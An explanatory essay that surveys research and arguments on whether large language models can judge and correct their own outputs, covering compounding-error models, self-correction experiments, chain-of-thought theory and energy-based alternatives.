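# Can large language models judge and improve their own outputs, and can they lead to general intelligence?

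## What does it mean for a language model to check and improve its own output?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers are often right but sometimes wrong even when they read fluently, and for several years researchers have tried to get the models to find and fix their own errors. Some critics argue that this cannot work because a system that only continues text cannot tell whether the text is correct. They think general intelligence (roughly, competence across the range of tasks people can do or learn, though the definition is disputed) will need a different kind of machine. Testing these claims requires clear definitions of "checking", "improving" and, less obviously, "language model".

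### How a model produces text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. The finite vocabulary is what makes this manageable, as LeCun and Manyika (2026) note in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of LLMs, and James Manyika, who heads research at Google. A sampling procedure then picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer text. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

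p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The network gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the procedure draws that token with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature that is chosen separately from the network. At τ = 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, and as τ approaches 0 the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1. The context is the text that the network can read at any step, and it has a maximum length. While the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, everything it carries from one token to the next can be recomputed from the context.

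A school buys 14 boxes of 27 pencils and gives away 58 pencils, which leaves 320. Suppose a model starts with 27 × 10 = 270 and then writes "27 × 4 =". It might give 108 a probability of 0.96 and 98 a probability of 0.02. (These probabilities are invented, and real models may split a number into several tokens.) About one time in fifty, the model will then write 98 and continue with 270 + 98 = 368 and 368 − 58 = 310. Every line after this mistake follows correctly from it. Intermediate text like this, written before the final answer, is called a chain of thought.

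The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The resulting model continues documents. Given the pencil question, it may answer, or it may add a second exercise about rulers, because worksheets often contain several exercises. Later stages train it to answer. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate good answers written by experts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training shifts the parameters towards the outputs they preferred. LeCun points out that if the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a machine can run and check it, so no human rater is needed.

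Reasoning models build on that last possibility. Developers typically give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write a long chain of thought for each, and reinforce the chains that end correctly. The model still produces one token at a time, but training changes which tokens are likely. After "27 × 4 = 98", a reasoning model may assign a good deal of probability to a remark that 25 × 4 is already 100. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), describes methods that reward such behaviour directly by making self-verification part of the training objective.

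### Judging an answer and improving it

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2024) divides self-correction into three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement that uses the feedback. Some systems skip the feedback and rewrite the response directly. The distinction matters because a system can succeed at feedback and fail at refinement. For example, a model might correctly identify 310 as wrong, then attribute the error to the subtraction, which was correct, and arrive at 300. Feedback also varies in how specific it is. "27 × 4 is wrong" is more useful than "wrong", and a model may be able to give one without the other.

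A model can also improve its output without judging it. For example, it can solve the pencil problem fifty times and return the most common final answer. If the slip turns up in only one attempt, the vote returns 320, though no step evaluated 310. This technique is called self-consistency, and Kamoi and colleagues distinguish it from self-correction because no answer gets revised. Yang and colleagues point out that it fails when a model has a systematic bias, because the chains of thought converge on the same mistake and the vote selects it.

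The hope behind self-correction is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with. They suggest that a suitably trained model with a good prompt should already have given its best response, so asking it to review that response adds no useful information and may distract it. A partial reply is that a first answer is one draw from a distribution, and a check can use a different method, such as comparing 27 × 4 with 25 × 4 in the pencil sum. Whether a second method helps models in practice is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how one arranges the check.

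### Four arrangements

The check may happen within a single chain of thought. After writing 98, the model writes that 25 × 4 is 100, so 98 is too small, and that the product is 108. It then gets 378 and finally 320. Nobody intervenes or sends a second prompt. The model cannot delete the wrong line from its context, so it has to add text that overrides it. Kamoi and colleagues call this generation-time correction, a term that also covers systems in which a separate critic comments on each step.

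In a second pass, the model has already answered 310, and a new prompt asks it to review its work. Huang and colleagues used three steps: the model answers, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers the question again with the feedback in view. They call this intrinsic self-correction because the model gets no outside help. The review prompt doesn't mention pencils or multiplication, but it isn't quite neutral, because a model that correctly answered 320 gets the same prompt and may switch to a wrong answer. The models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 did lose accuracy this way, but they are now old.

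Revision with external feedback uses information that the model did not produce. For example, a calculator might return 378 for 27 × 14 when the model had written 368. The model doesn't need to have flagged its answer as doubtful, but it has to detect the mismatch and redo the subtraction. Test results, search results, a proof checker's output or a person's comment can also provide this feedback.

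Some experiments give the model external feedback indirectly. For example, an experimenter with the answer key might ask for a revision only when the first answer is wrong. If the correct answer is 320, a model that said 320 is not asked to revise, so it cannot switch to a wrong answer, while a model that said 310 learns that 310 is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the gains in some earlier work came from such oracle labels and vanished without them. Kamoi and colleagues add that a fair test should, as far as is practical, let the model use the same information for its first answer as for its correction. They criticize systems that consult a search engine only when revising. Providing a calculator only for the review seems open to the same criticism, because the model could have used it on the first attempt.

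None of this changes the model's parameters, so the same slip still has a one in fifty chance of occurring the next time. Further training on the model's own judgements is meant to lower that chance. The model solves many problems several times each and grades its attempts, by voting or scoring, and training then makes the approved chains of reasoning more probable. If the model approves the chains that end in 320, then 108 becomes a more likely continuation of "27 × 4 =", and the benefit may carry over to other sums. But training makes the slip more likely if the model approves 310. Yang and colleagues observe that mislabelled examples do harm because training reinforces them in the parameters.

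Such training methods differ considerably in how much they rely on the model's own judgement. STaR, a 2022 method, trains a model on reasoning the model has written. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier survey, lists it among methods whose feedback comes from the language model. Yang and colleagues put it in their least automated class because it needs both questions and correct answers from outside. Both descriptions are defensible because the model writes the reasoning, but part of the grading relies on an answer key. Other methods need only questions from outside, and in a few the model writes the questions too.

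### What people mean by "an LLM"

"The model" in these descriptions may mean a next-token predictor that has only been pretrained. It may also mean a reasoning model, which is the same kind of network after reinforcement learning has changed its parameters, or a whole system in which a program lets the network call a calculator, run code, search the web, and store notes for a later session. Many disagreements about what LLMs can do depend on which of these the speaker means.

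LeCun uses the term "pure LLM" narrowly. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that a pure LLM does not search through candidate answers for a good one. Some systems generate many candidates and have a separate network rate them, but he no longer considers these pure LLMs and calls their search very primitive. Suppose such a system generates fifty solutions to the pencil problem and its rater picks one that ends in 320. A user might say that the LLM had checked its work, while LeCun would say that something else had checked it, but both would be describing the same event. Reasoning models are harder to classify his way because a single network, with no separate rater, may write out an approach, abandon it and try another. Whether that counts as search depends partly on how search is defined.

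Memory raises the same difficulty. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* gives another limitation: LLMs work within a fixed context window and do not learn from new experience. This is true of a network with fixed parameters. But a system that saves a note about the slip in 27 × 4 and loads it into the context next week has a kind of memory, even though the network itself has learned nothing. Yang and colleagues make roughly this distinction between improving a model's internal capabilities and building agents that adapt through tools, memory and their surroundings.

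Even a company that sells an alternative to LLMs relies on the wider sense. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) proposes reasoning with an energy-based model, which gives each candidate answer a single score and looks for answers that score well. The paper also describes the best current reasoning systems as compounds of several parts, in which LLMs play a central role by generating candidates. It objects that approaches using LLMs alone "typically lack" a score for half-finished reasoning, but this objection applies much less to an LLM with a good checker attached.

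A result about self-correction means little unless we know what was inside the system and what came from outside. Without that information, critics can credit every success to the tools, and enthusiasts can credit the network with work done by a calculator.

### Two claims and the inference between them

Eve Bodnia, the founder and chief executive of Logical Intelligence, holds that an LLM produces one token at a time "with no ability to inspect its own reasoning mid-process", according to the notes to her interview on the podcast AI & I. This is a claim about the architecture, so it covers every model of this design. Huang and colleagues similarly concluded from experiments that LLMs "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning", but they tested particular models under particular prompts and put the word "Yet" in their title. Their evidence that some models failed to judge their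 answers is much weaker than a claim that no such model could.

Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can lead to general intelligence. In a 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that human-level AI will not come "by just scaling up LLMs". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, grants in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that they are useful but doubts that they will ever deliver the revolution their developers promised. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended the potential of the current architecture in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported.

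The two claims often travel together. IoT M2M Council's *Logical unveils Energy-Based Reasoning* reports that Kona, Bodnia's energy-based model, is designed to learn by recognising and correcting its own mistakes, and quotes her as seeing in it "the first credible signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The Generalist's *Everyone is betting on bigger LLMs* has her arguing that LLMs are structurally incapable of genuine reasoning. These are a founder's statements about her own product and its competitors. Spelled out, the argument they suggest runs roughly as follows:

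1. An LLM cannot judge whether its own output is correct.
2. A system that cannot judge its output cannot improve it.
3. A system that cannot improve its output cannot become generally intelligent.
4. Therefore an LLM cannot become generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, but one premise is false as stated, because a system can improve its output without being able to judge it. A majority vote improved the answer to the pencil problem without anything judging it, and in the calculator example the judgement came from outside the system. The premise could be narrowed to the claim that a system that cannot judge its output cannot improve it unaided. But then the argument also needs the premise that general intelligence requires unaided improvement, which looks too strong, since accountants use spreadsheets and mathematicians rely on referees. A defender might answer that people use their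 own judgement to decide when to consult a spreadsheet and whether to believe it. This supports a weaker premise, that general intelligence needs some capacity for self-evaluation. Under that premise, a complete inability to judge would still count against general intelligence.

Either claim could be true while the other is false. A model might never be able to tell on its own whether 310 or 320 is the right answer and yet, with the help of calculators, test suites, proof checkers and laboratory instruments, do everything that people can do. The claim that LLMs cannot judge their own outputs would then be true of that model, and the claim that they cannot lead to general intelligence would be false, at least if "LLM" covers the whole system. This is possible but perhaps unlikely, because a great many human tasks have no outside checker.

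A model could catch every mistake in its arithmetic, code and prose and still be unable to learn a new trade after its training ends or predict what happens to a stack of boxes when someone pulls out the bottom one. It would be able to judge its own output but would lack general intelligence. Much of LeCun's case concerns missing abilities like these. He wants machines with a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation, and he doubts that training on text supplies one. His position overlaps with Bodnia's, since he also holds that intelligent inference needs one component to check proposed answers and another to search for them. But he thinks the search should run in an abstract representation of the problem rather than in tokens, so a language model that judged its own text perfectly would meet only part of his objection.

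## Does producing text one token at a time rule out catching mistakes?

The best-known argument that LLMs cannot recover from their mistakes is a one-line calculation. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each new token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

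With e = 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 37% at 100 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000. A better model only delays this decline. The chance falls to one half at roughly (ln 2)/e tokens, which is 69 tokens for e = 0.01 and 693 for e = 0.001. On his slide, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", by which he means a system that plans its answer before putting it into words.

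### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that it assumes errors are independent, equally likely at every position, and never repaired by the model. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows that by September 2025 he had added that assumption to his slide without changing the slide's conclusion.

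Fridman asked LeCun whether a text that starts to go wrong might return to the truth, since the truth is well represented in the training data. LeCun said no, because developers can train a model to answer the questions that most people ask, but there will always be a long tail of unusual ones on which it produces nonsense. That may be right, but it is a different argument, in which e is small for familiar questions and large for unusual ones, and the length of the answer doesn't matter. When LeCun and Manyika discussed the limitations of LLMs in 2026, LeCun listed three, including the long tail but not compounding errors.

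LeCun's argument also depends on what it means to leave "the set of correct answers", which his slide shows as a smaller tree inside the tree of all possible token sequences. Suppose a model working on the pencil problem has just written "27 × 4 = 98". If a correct answer can't contain a false line, the text has left the smaller tree for good. But if a correct answer can contain a false line followed by a correction, the text is still inside that tree, and e is the probability of a mistake that the model never corrects. That could be far lower than the probability of making a mistake.

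Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that errors are equally likely everywhere. They divide tokens into a few key ones, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and a majority that grammar and the surrounding words largely settle. If k of the n tokens are key, their model is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non approaches zero as context accumulates. One study they cite found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. With e_key = 0.01 and no other errors, a text of 1,000 tokens would then be correct 40% of the time rather than 0.004%.

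This is a large improvement, but a fixed share of 9% still gives exponential decay. At 10,000 tokens the chance is about 0.01%. To avoid exponential decay, k has to grow more slowly than n, which could happen if even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The 9% figure may also be too low, because a token can be decisive without depending on distant context. The whole answer to the pencil problem depends on the "108", for example, which depends only on the few characters before it.

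### Adding repair

The assumption that matters most for self-correction is that errors are permanent. Miranda proposes replacing it with a chain that has two states, on track and off track, and some probability of returning from the second to the first. Let r be the probability that a model repairs a flawed state at any given step, and let sₜ be the probability that the state is sound after t steps. Then

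sₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)sₜ + r(1 − sₜ)

At each token, a sound state stays sound with probability 1 − e, and a flawed one becomes sound with probability r. If sₜ is the share of states that are sound after t tokens, setting sₜ₊₁ equal to sₜ gives a long-run share of r/(e + r). For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 91%, and the share barely changes after the first few dozen tokens.

| Tokens (e = 0.01) | No repair | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
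|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 39.2% | 56.6% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |

Any repair keeps the chance of being on track from falling to zero, but weak repair doesn't help much. A model that repairs errors a tenth as often as it makes them ends up on track only 9% of the time. Unlike LeCun's formula, the table gives the chance that the reasoning is sound at a given point, whatever mistakes came earlier, which is what matters when the reader only wants the final answer.

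Miranda offers this model as a hypothesis to test and reports no data. He mostly has in mind systems with an outside checker, such as a program that verifies proofs and lets the language model go back and try again. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model corrects its errors without such help.

### Long runs of simple steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task whose only difficulty is its length. They gave models a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan.

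Without a chain of thought, nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth. The error rate rose as the task went on. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a near-perfect first turn.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation record to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the record had no errors, so length alone lowers it somewhat. It fell further as they added more errors. A model that sees its own mistakes in the context becomes more likely to make others, which they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. LeCun's formula is too optimistic for such models in one respect,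 because an early error raises the rate of later ones.

The reasoning models in the same study did not become less accurate when the record contained earlier mistakes, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. To get through 2,100 steps half the time, a system needs an effective error rate of about one in 3,000 steps, and each step takes several tokens. These models date from 2025, and all of them produce text one token at a time.

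The study also turns LeCun's formula round. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

Raising p from 99% to 99.9%, which looks trivial on a short test, therefore multiplies the length of feasible tasks by ten. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, a draft post, guesses that AI companies have used more data and computing power to lower the error rate until models can finish the tasks people give them. In that case, LLMs could be useful for long tasks even if LeCun were right about the shape of the curve.

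Later work has found that only some long runs succeed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model works through MD5, an algorithm that scrambles data into a short fingerprint, using 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier results. At 99% accuracy per call, only 14% of runs would finish without an error. The system used repetition and voting to make its arithmetic reliable, so the result is evidence more about a well-designed procedure than about unaided generation. *LEAD* (2026) likewise finds that models need a long task broken into parts before they can execute it stably.

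The newest models still have this problem. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether they can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event mechanically causes the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell much less when the same model ran inside Codex CLI, a coding tool. An obvious explanation is that the tool let the model run its code and fix mistakes, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The problem also isn't limited to language. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced a small world model and found that the two versions that predicted single steps most accurately did worse than random actions when planning over a longer horizon.

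### Does a reasoning model repair a bad start?

None of these experiments directly measures how often a model goes back and fixes a mistake. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The researchers took chains of thought that two small open reasoning models had written for competition mathematics problems, and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. When that step pointed to a wrong answer, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average. Part of this gap could reflect question difficulty, but the gap persisted when the researchers grouped questions by difficulty.

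In a more controlled test, they gave each model a correct solution as the start of its own reasoning, changed the resulting number by 1 or 10, and let the model continue from the word "Alternatively". The 7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the unaltered solution and 28.5% from the altered one. The 8-billion-parameter model did so 71.4% and 37.0% of the time. So the models repaired the planted error in a substantial minority of cases, which the compounding formula rules out, but they usually failed to. On a separate benchmark of flawed first steps, the accuracy of eight open models fell by at most 11.4%. How often models repair errors evidently varies a great deal with the model and the kind of error, and a slip planted at the end of a convincing solution may be unusually hard to notice.

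### What METR's time horizons add

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

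A solution of 10,000 tokens is modest for several hours of programming. A model that finishes one half the time must have an unrepaired error rate of about 0.007% per token. At a rate of 1% (e = 0.01), it would have essentially no chance. The horizons therefore rule out the formula with pessimistic values of e, but they don't show whether the models rarely make mistakes or often correct them. As *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out, METR's figure describes whole tasks in human time, not the error rate per step. The models may also run code and read the error messages, so some of the repair comes from outside the model.

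Another limit of these numbers is that most of the tasks involve software, where mistakes are often obvious. METR also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% in a March 2026 correction, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its collection contains too few tasks of that length. Even a model with a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is too often for work such as accounting.

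### A failure that comes from training

Next-token prediction can also fail in ways other than compounding errors. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a simple puzzle that models fail to learn through standard training. It can be pictured as a star-shaped map in which five roads lead out of a central town, each through its own string of villages. The model receives the name of the central town, the name of a village at the end of one road, and a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring places. It has to write out the route from the centre to that village.

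A person would start at the destination and trace the road back, but training discourages the model from learning this. When the model predicts each place on a training route, it is given the correct earlier places, so from the second village onwards it only has to look up which link leads out of the last one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's reactions. The shortcut handles every token except the first village, and the remaining training signal is too weak to teach the model how to choose that one. When the model has to produce a route by itself, it picks a road at random and follows it without error, so it reaches the right village only one time in five.

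This failure is real, and lowering the rate of random slips wouldn't fix it. But it comes from how the model learned, and several changes remove it. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that training the model to write the route backwards makes the puzzle easy. They also had some success with hiding the correct earlier places during training, which makes the shortcut useless. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, solved the puzzle by training a network to predict both the token after a passage and the token before a later passage. A reasoning model could, in principle, trace the route backwards in its chain of thought and then write the answer forwards, still one token at a time.

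Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, tried a related remedy. At chosen points, their network computes several steps ahead internally before it outputs a token, and training compares those steps with the tokens that follow. It solved 35.5% of full-size Sudoku puzzles, against 12.5% for an ordinary network. A third network, which got extra computation but no training in looking ahead, also scored 12.5%. The gain on mazes was only three percentage points. None of these networks wrote out any reasoning first, so the comparison shows how much accuracy a network loses by having to answer immediately.

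### A fixed amount of work per token

LeCun also makes an argument about effort. The Harvard slides describe LLMs as having a constant number of computational steps between input and output. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he contrasted this with people, who spend longer on harder questions. He added that a model's total computation is proportional to the number of tokens it produces. This matters because a model can therefore do more computation on a question by producing more tokens.

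Nearly all LLMs are built on transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. A longer input means more work within each layer but no more layers, so the number of steps the network can perform in sequence stays the same. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that produces its answer in one pass, with numbers of realistic precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve.

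Some easy tasks probably lie outside that class. If someone puts five different coins under five cups and rearranges the cups a thousand times, announcing each move, a child with a pencil can work out where every coin ends up. But a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do this in one pass for arbitrarily long lists of moves if, as most theorists believe, two particular classes of problem are different.

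A chain of thought makes the task easy for a model, as the pencil does for the child. After each move, the model can write down the new arrangement, so the next pass only has to apply one move to it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain depends on how many intermediate tokens the model can write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can handle the cups and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with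 T intermediate tokens, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates.

These theorems show that generating text one token at a time doesn't make checking impossible in principle. If an ordinary program can check an answer in polynomial time, some transformer with a long enough chain of thought can check it too. The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them or that the model will carry out a million steps without a mistake.

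### Are some tasks too complex to verify?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) nevertheless argue that LLMs cannot perform tasks above a certain complexity or verify that others have performed them correctly. Processing N tokens takes an LLM on the order of N²·d operations, where d is the size of the vectors that represent each token. They conclude that if a task requires more operations than that, the model cannot have carried it out, and whatever it writes is a guess. One of their examples is multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers), which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method.

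The principle is sound for a single pass, because a machine cannot complete a task that needs more steps than it performs. The matrix multiplication example is weaker, because a prompt that spells out both matrices contains 2n² numbers, which already makes N² larger than n³. Also, n³ is the number of steps for one method, and faster methods exist. Checking a product takes even fewer steps. To test whether A × B = C, a program can multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare the results, which takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 100, this means 30,000 multiplications instead of a million, and repeating the test a few times with new random columns makes it very unlikely to miss an error.

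A long chain of thought weakens the general claim, because each extra token adds computation. Sikka and Sikka reply that each step of a reasoning model has the same limit as before, and that far too few tokens are available for many tasks. The limit on each step matters little, because the theorems above show that a model can divide any polynomial-time computation into steps small enough for it. The shortage of tokens is a serious practical constraint, since writing out a million multiplications would be slow, expensive and error-prone. But that constraint depends on budgets and reliability, which have both changed quickly, and not on the architecture.

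Tools make a bigger difference. A program that multiplies matrices is a few lines long whatever the size of the matrices, so a model that can write and run it needs to get only those lines right. Sikka and Sikka mention combining LLMs with other components as a way around the limits they describe, so their argument applies only to the network itself, the narrowest sense of "LLM".

Another of their examples still holds. A model could easily add up the distances on a proposed route through a hundred cities, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no shorter route exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method is possible. That limit applies equally to people, conventional software and any architecture that might replace the LLM.

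## Do energy-based models judge answers in a way language models cannot?

A language model can in principle check an answer if its chain of thought is long enough, but its network directly computes only probabilities for the next token. An energy-based model (EBM) computes a score for a complete answer, so it looks like the obvious replacement if language models fail because they cannot judge answers. LeCun has long recommended EBMs for reasoning, and he chairs the technical research board of Logical Intelligence, which is developing one commercially.

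### Scoring one answer and scoring all of them

An EBM is a function E(x, y) that takes a question x and a candidate answer y and returns one number, the energy. A low energy means the answer fits the question. For Sudoku, anyone can write this function by hand by counting the pairs of equal digits that share a row, column or box. A correct grid has energy 0, and a grid with two sevens in one row has an energy of at least 1. A proof checker is also an energy function, as Miranda points out, with energy 0 for a valid proof and infinity for an invalid one. For most questions, nobody can write the function by hand, so a neural network has to learn it from examples.

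To turn energies into probabilities, one divides by a sum over every possible answer y′:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(−E(x, y′))

Computing the numerator takes one run of the network. The sum Z has Vᵀ terms for a vocabulary of V tokens and answers T tokens long. With 50,000 tokens and a 20-token answer, that is about 10⁹⁴ terms, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and far too many to add up. An autoregressive model also normalises, but over one token at a time, so for the same answer it adds up 50,000 numbers twenty times, or a million in all.

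Often nobody needs Z. It is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when a program compares two answers, and an EBM can rank 310 against 320 in the pencil problem with two runs of the network. Finding a good answer that nobody has proposed yet is harder. If answers consist of continuous numbers, a program can start from a random guess and repeatedly move it a small step in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

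y ← y − α∇E(x, y)

Here ∇E is the gradient, which points in the direction in which E increases fastest, and α sets the step size. This procedure, called gradient descent, can get stuck at an answer that is better than all nearby answers but still wrong.

### Logical Intelligence's case against LLMs

Logical Intelligence describes reasoning as planning, where a system needs to know partway through whether its plan can still work and, if not, which part has failed. The company says three features of LLMs make this difficult. LLMs write their reasoning one token at a time, so revising an early step usually means regenerating a long stretch of text. Pretraining scores each next token rather than the correctness of the whole chain. Tokens are also discrete, so an answer can't be partly "98" and partly "108", and a program can't use a gradient to improve a written solution in small steps.

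The company says Kona avoids all three problems. Kona produces a complete line of reasoning at once as continuous numbers, gives the whole line one energy, and uses approximate gradients to revise any part of it. The company also claims that Kona can score a half-finished line of reasoning and find the step where it went wrong. On the pencil problem, such a model should give a high energy to the solution that ends in 310 and trace the error to "27 × 4 = 98".

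It is easy to see how the Sudoku count locates an error, because each row, column and box has its own count of duplicates, and a row with a count above zero contains a mistake. It is less obvious how this works for reasoning in general. Once 98 becomes 108, the next two lines are also wrong, so a model that changes only the faulty line may raise the energy before it can lower it. How well a learned energy handles this depends on what the network has learned, and the company has not published measurements of how often Kona finds the right step.

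The complaints about editing and discreteness describe real inconveniences. The complaint about local scoring is weaker, because it applies to pretraining but not to the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The company partly concedes this when it says that long chains get worse without "costly post-training and search".

### A mapping between the two kinds of model

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) dispute that the two kinds of model differ in what they can express. They prove that the two kinds map one-to-one, and that paired models give every answer the same probability.

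They work with a score in which higher is better, so it is the energy with its sign reversed. Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of a score r for each token, given the tokens before it. Any score for a whole answer fits this form, because one can assign all of it to the last token. The matching autoregressive model needs a different token score, q:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s + a), where V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, b))

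Here s is the text so far, a is a possible next token, and s + a is the text with that token added. The sum runs over every token b that could come next. The soft value V measures how good the possible continuations are, giving the most weight to the best ones. The last token has no continuation, so its q equals r, and one can compute q for earlier tokens by working backwards.

In a simple example, each answer has two tokens. The first is A or B, and both score 0. The second is C or D. After A, C and D both score 0, but after B, C scores 3 and D scores −3.

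| Answer | Total score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0 | 1.00 | 4.5% |
| A, D | 0 | 1.00 | 4.5% |
| B, C | 3 | 20.09 | 90.7% |
| B, D | −3 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

The EBM therefore puts 91% of its probability on answers that start with B. An autoregressive model that used only r would start with B half the time. The mapping adds the soft values, which are log(1 + 1) = 0.69 after A and log(20.09 + 0.05) = 3.00 after B. Exponentiating these gives weights of 2 and 20.1, so the converted model also starts with B 91% of the time. The average score after either first token is 0, so the preference for B comes entirely from its one high-scoring continuation. The converted model still writes from left to right, but its choice of first token takes the possible continuations into account.

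This answers part of Logical Intelligence's objection. The probability that an autoregressive model gives to a half-finished text equals the combined probability of all its completions, so in the example the half-finished answer "B" has a probability of 91%. But this probability only compares "B" with its alternatives. If the scores of all four answers were ten points lower, every probability in the table would stay the same, so four terrible answers could get the same probabilities as four good ones. Raw energies could distinguish these cases if training had fixed their overall level, but training an EBM only to match the probabilities of answers doesn't fix it.

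Blondel and colleagues also connect the mapping to how developers train LLMs after pretraining. That training usually rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting away from its earlier version, p_ref. The distribution that best balances the two is

p*(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y))

where R is the reward for a whole answer. This is an EBM, so they describe reinforcement learning as distilling an EBM into an autoregressive model. On this view, developers of reasoning models already use a score for the complete answer, but they use it during training.

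### Limits of the mapping

The proof concerns unrestricted functions, which can be pictured as a table with an entry for every possible text. Real networks have limited parameters and may be unable to represent the function that the mapping requires. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the autoregressive model has the harder task in one respect, because it must score the next token and also account for every possible continuation, using only the text so far. An EBM's network can process a finished answer in both directions. For an autoregressive model to score the first line of a mathematical proof correctly, the score must reflect whether the proof can be completed from there. Nobody has yet established which of the two functions is harder to learn.

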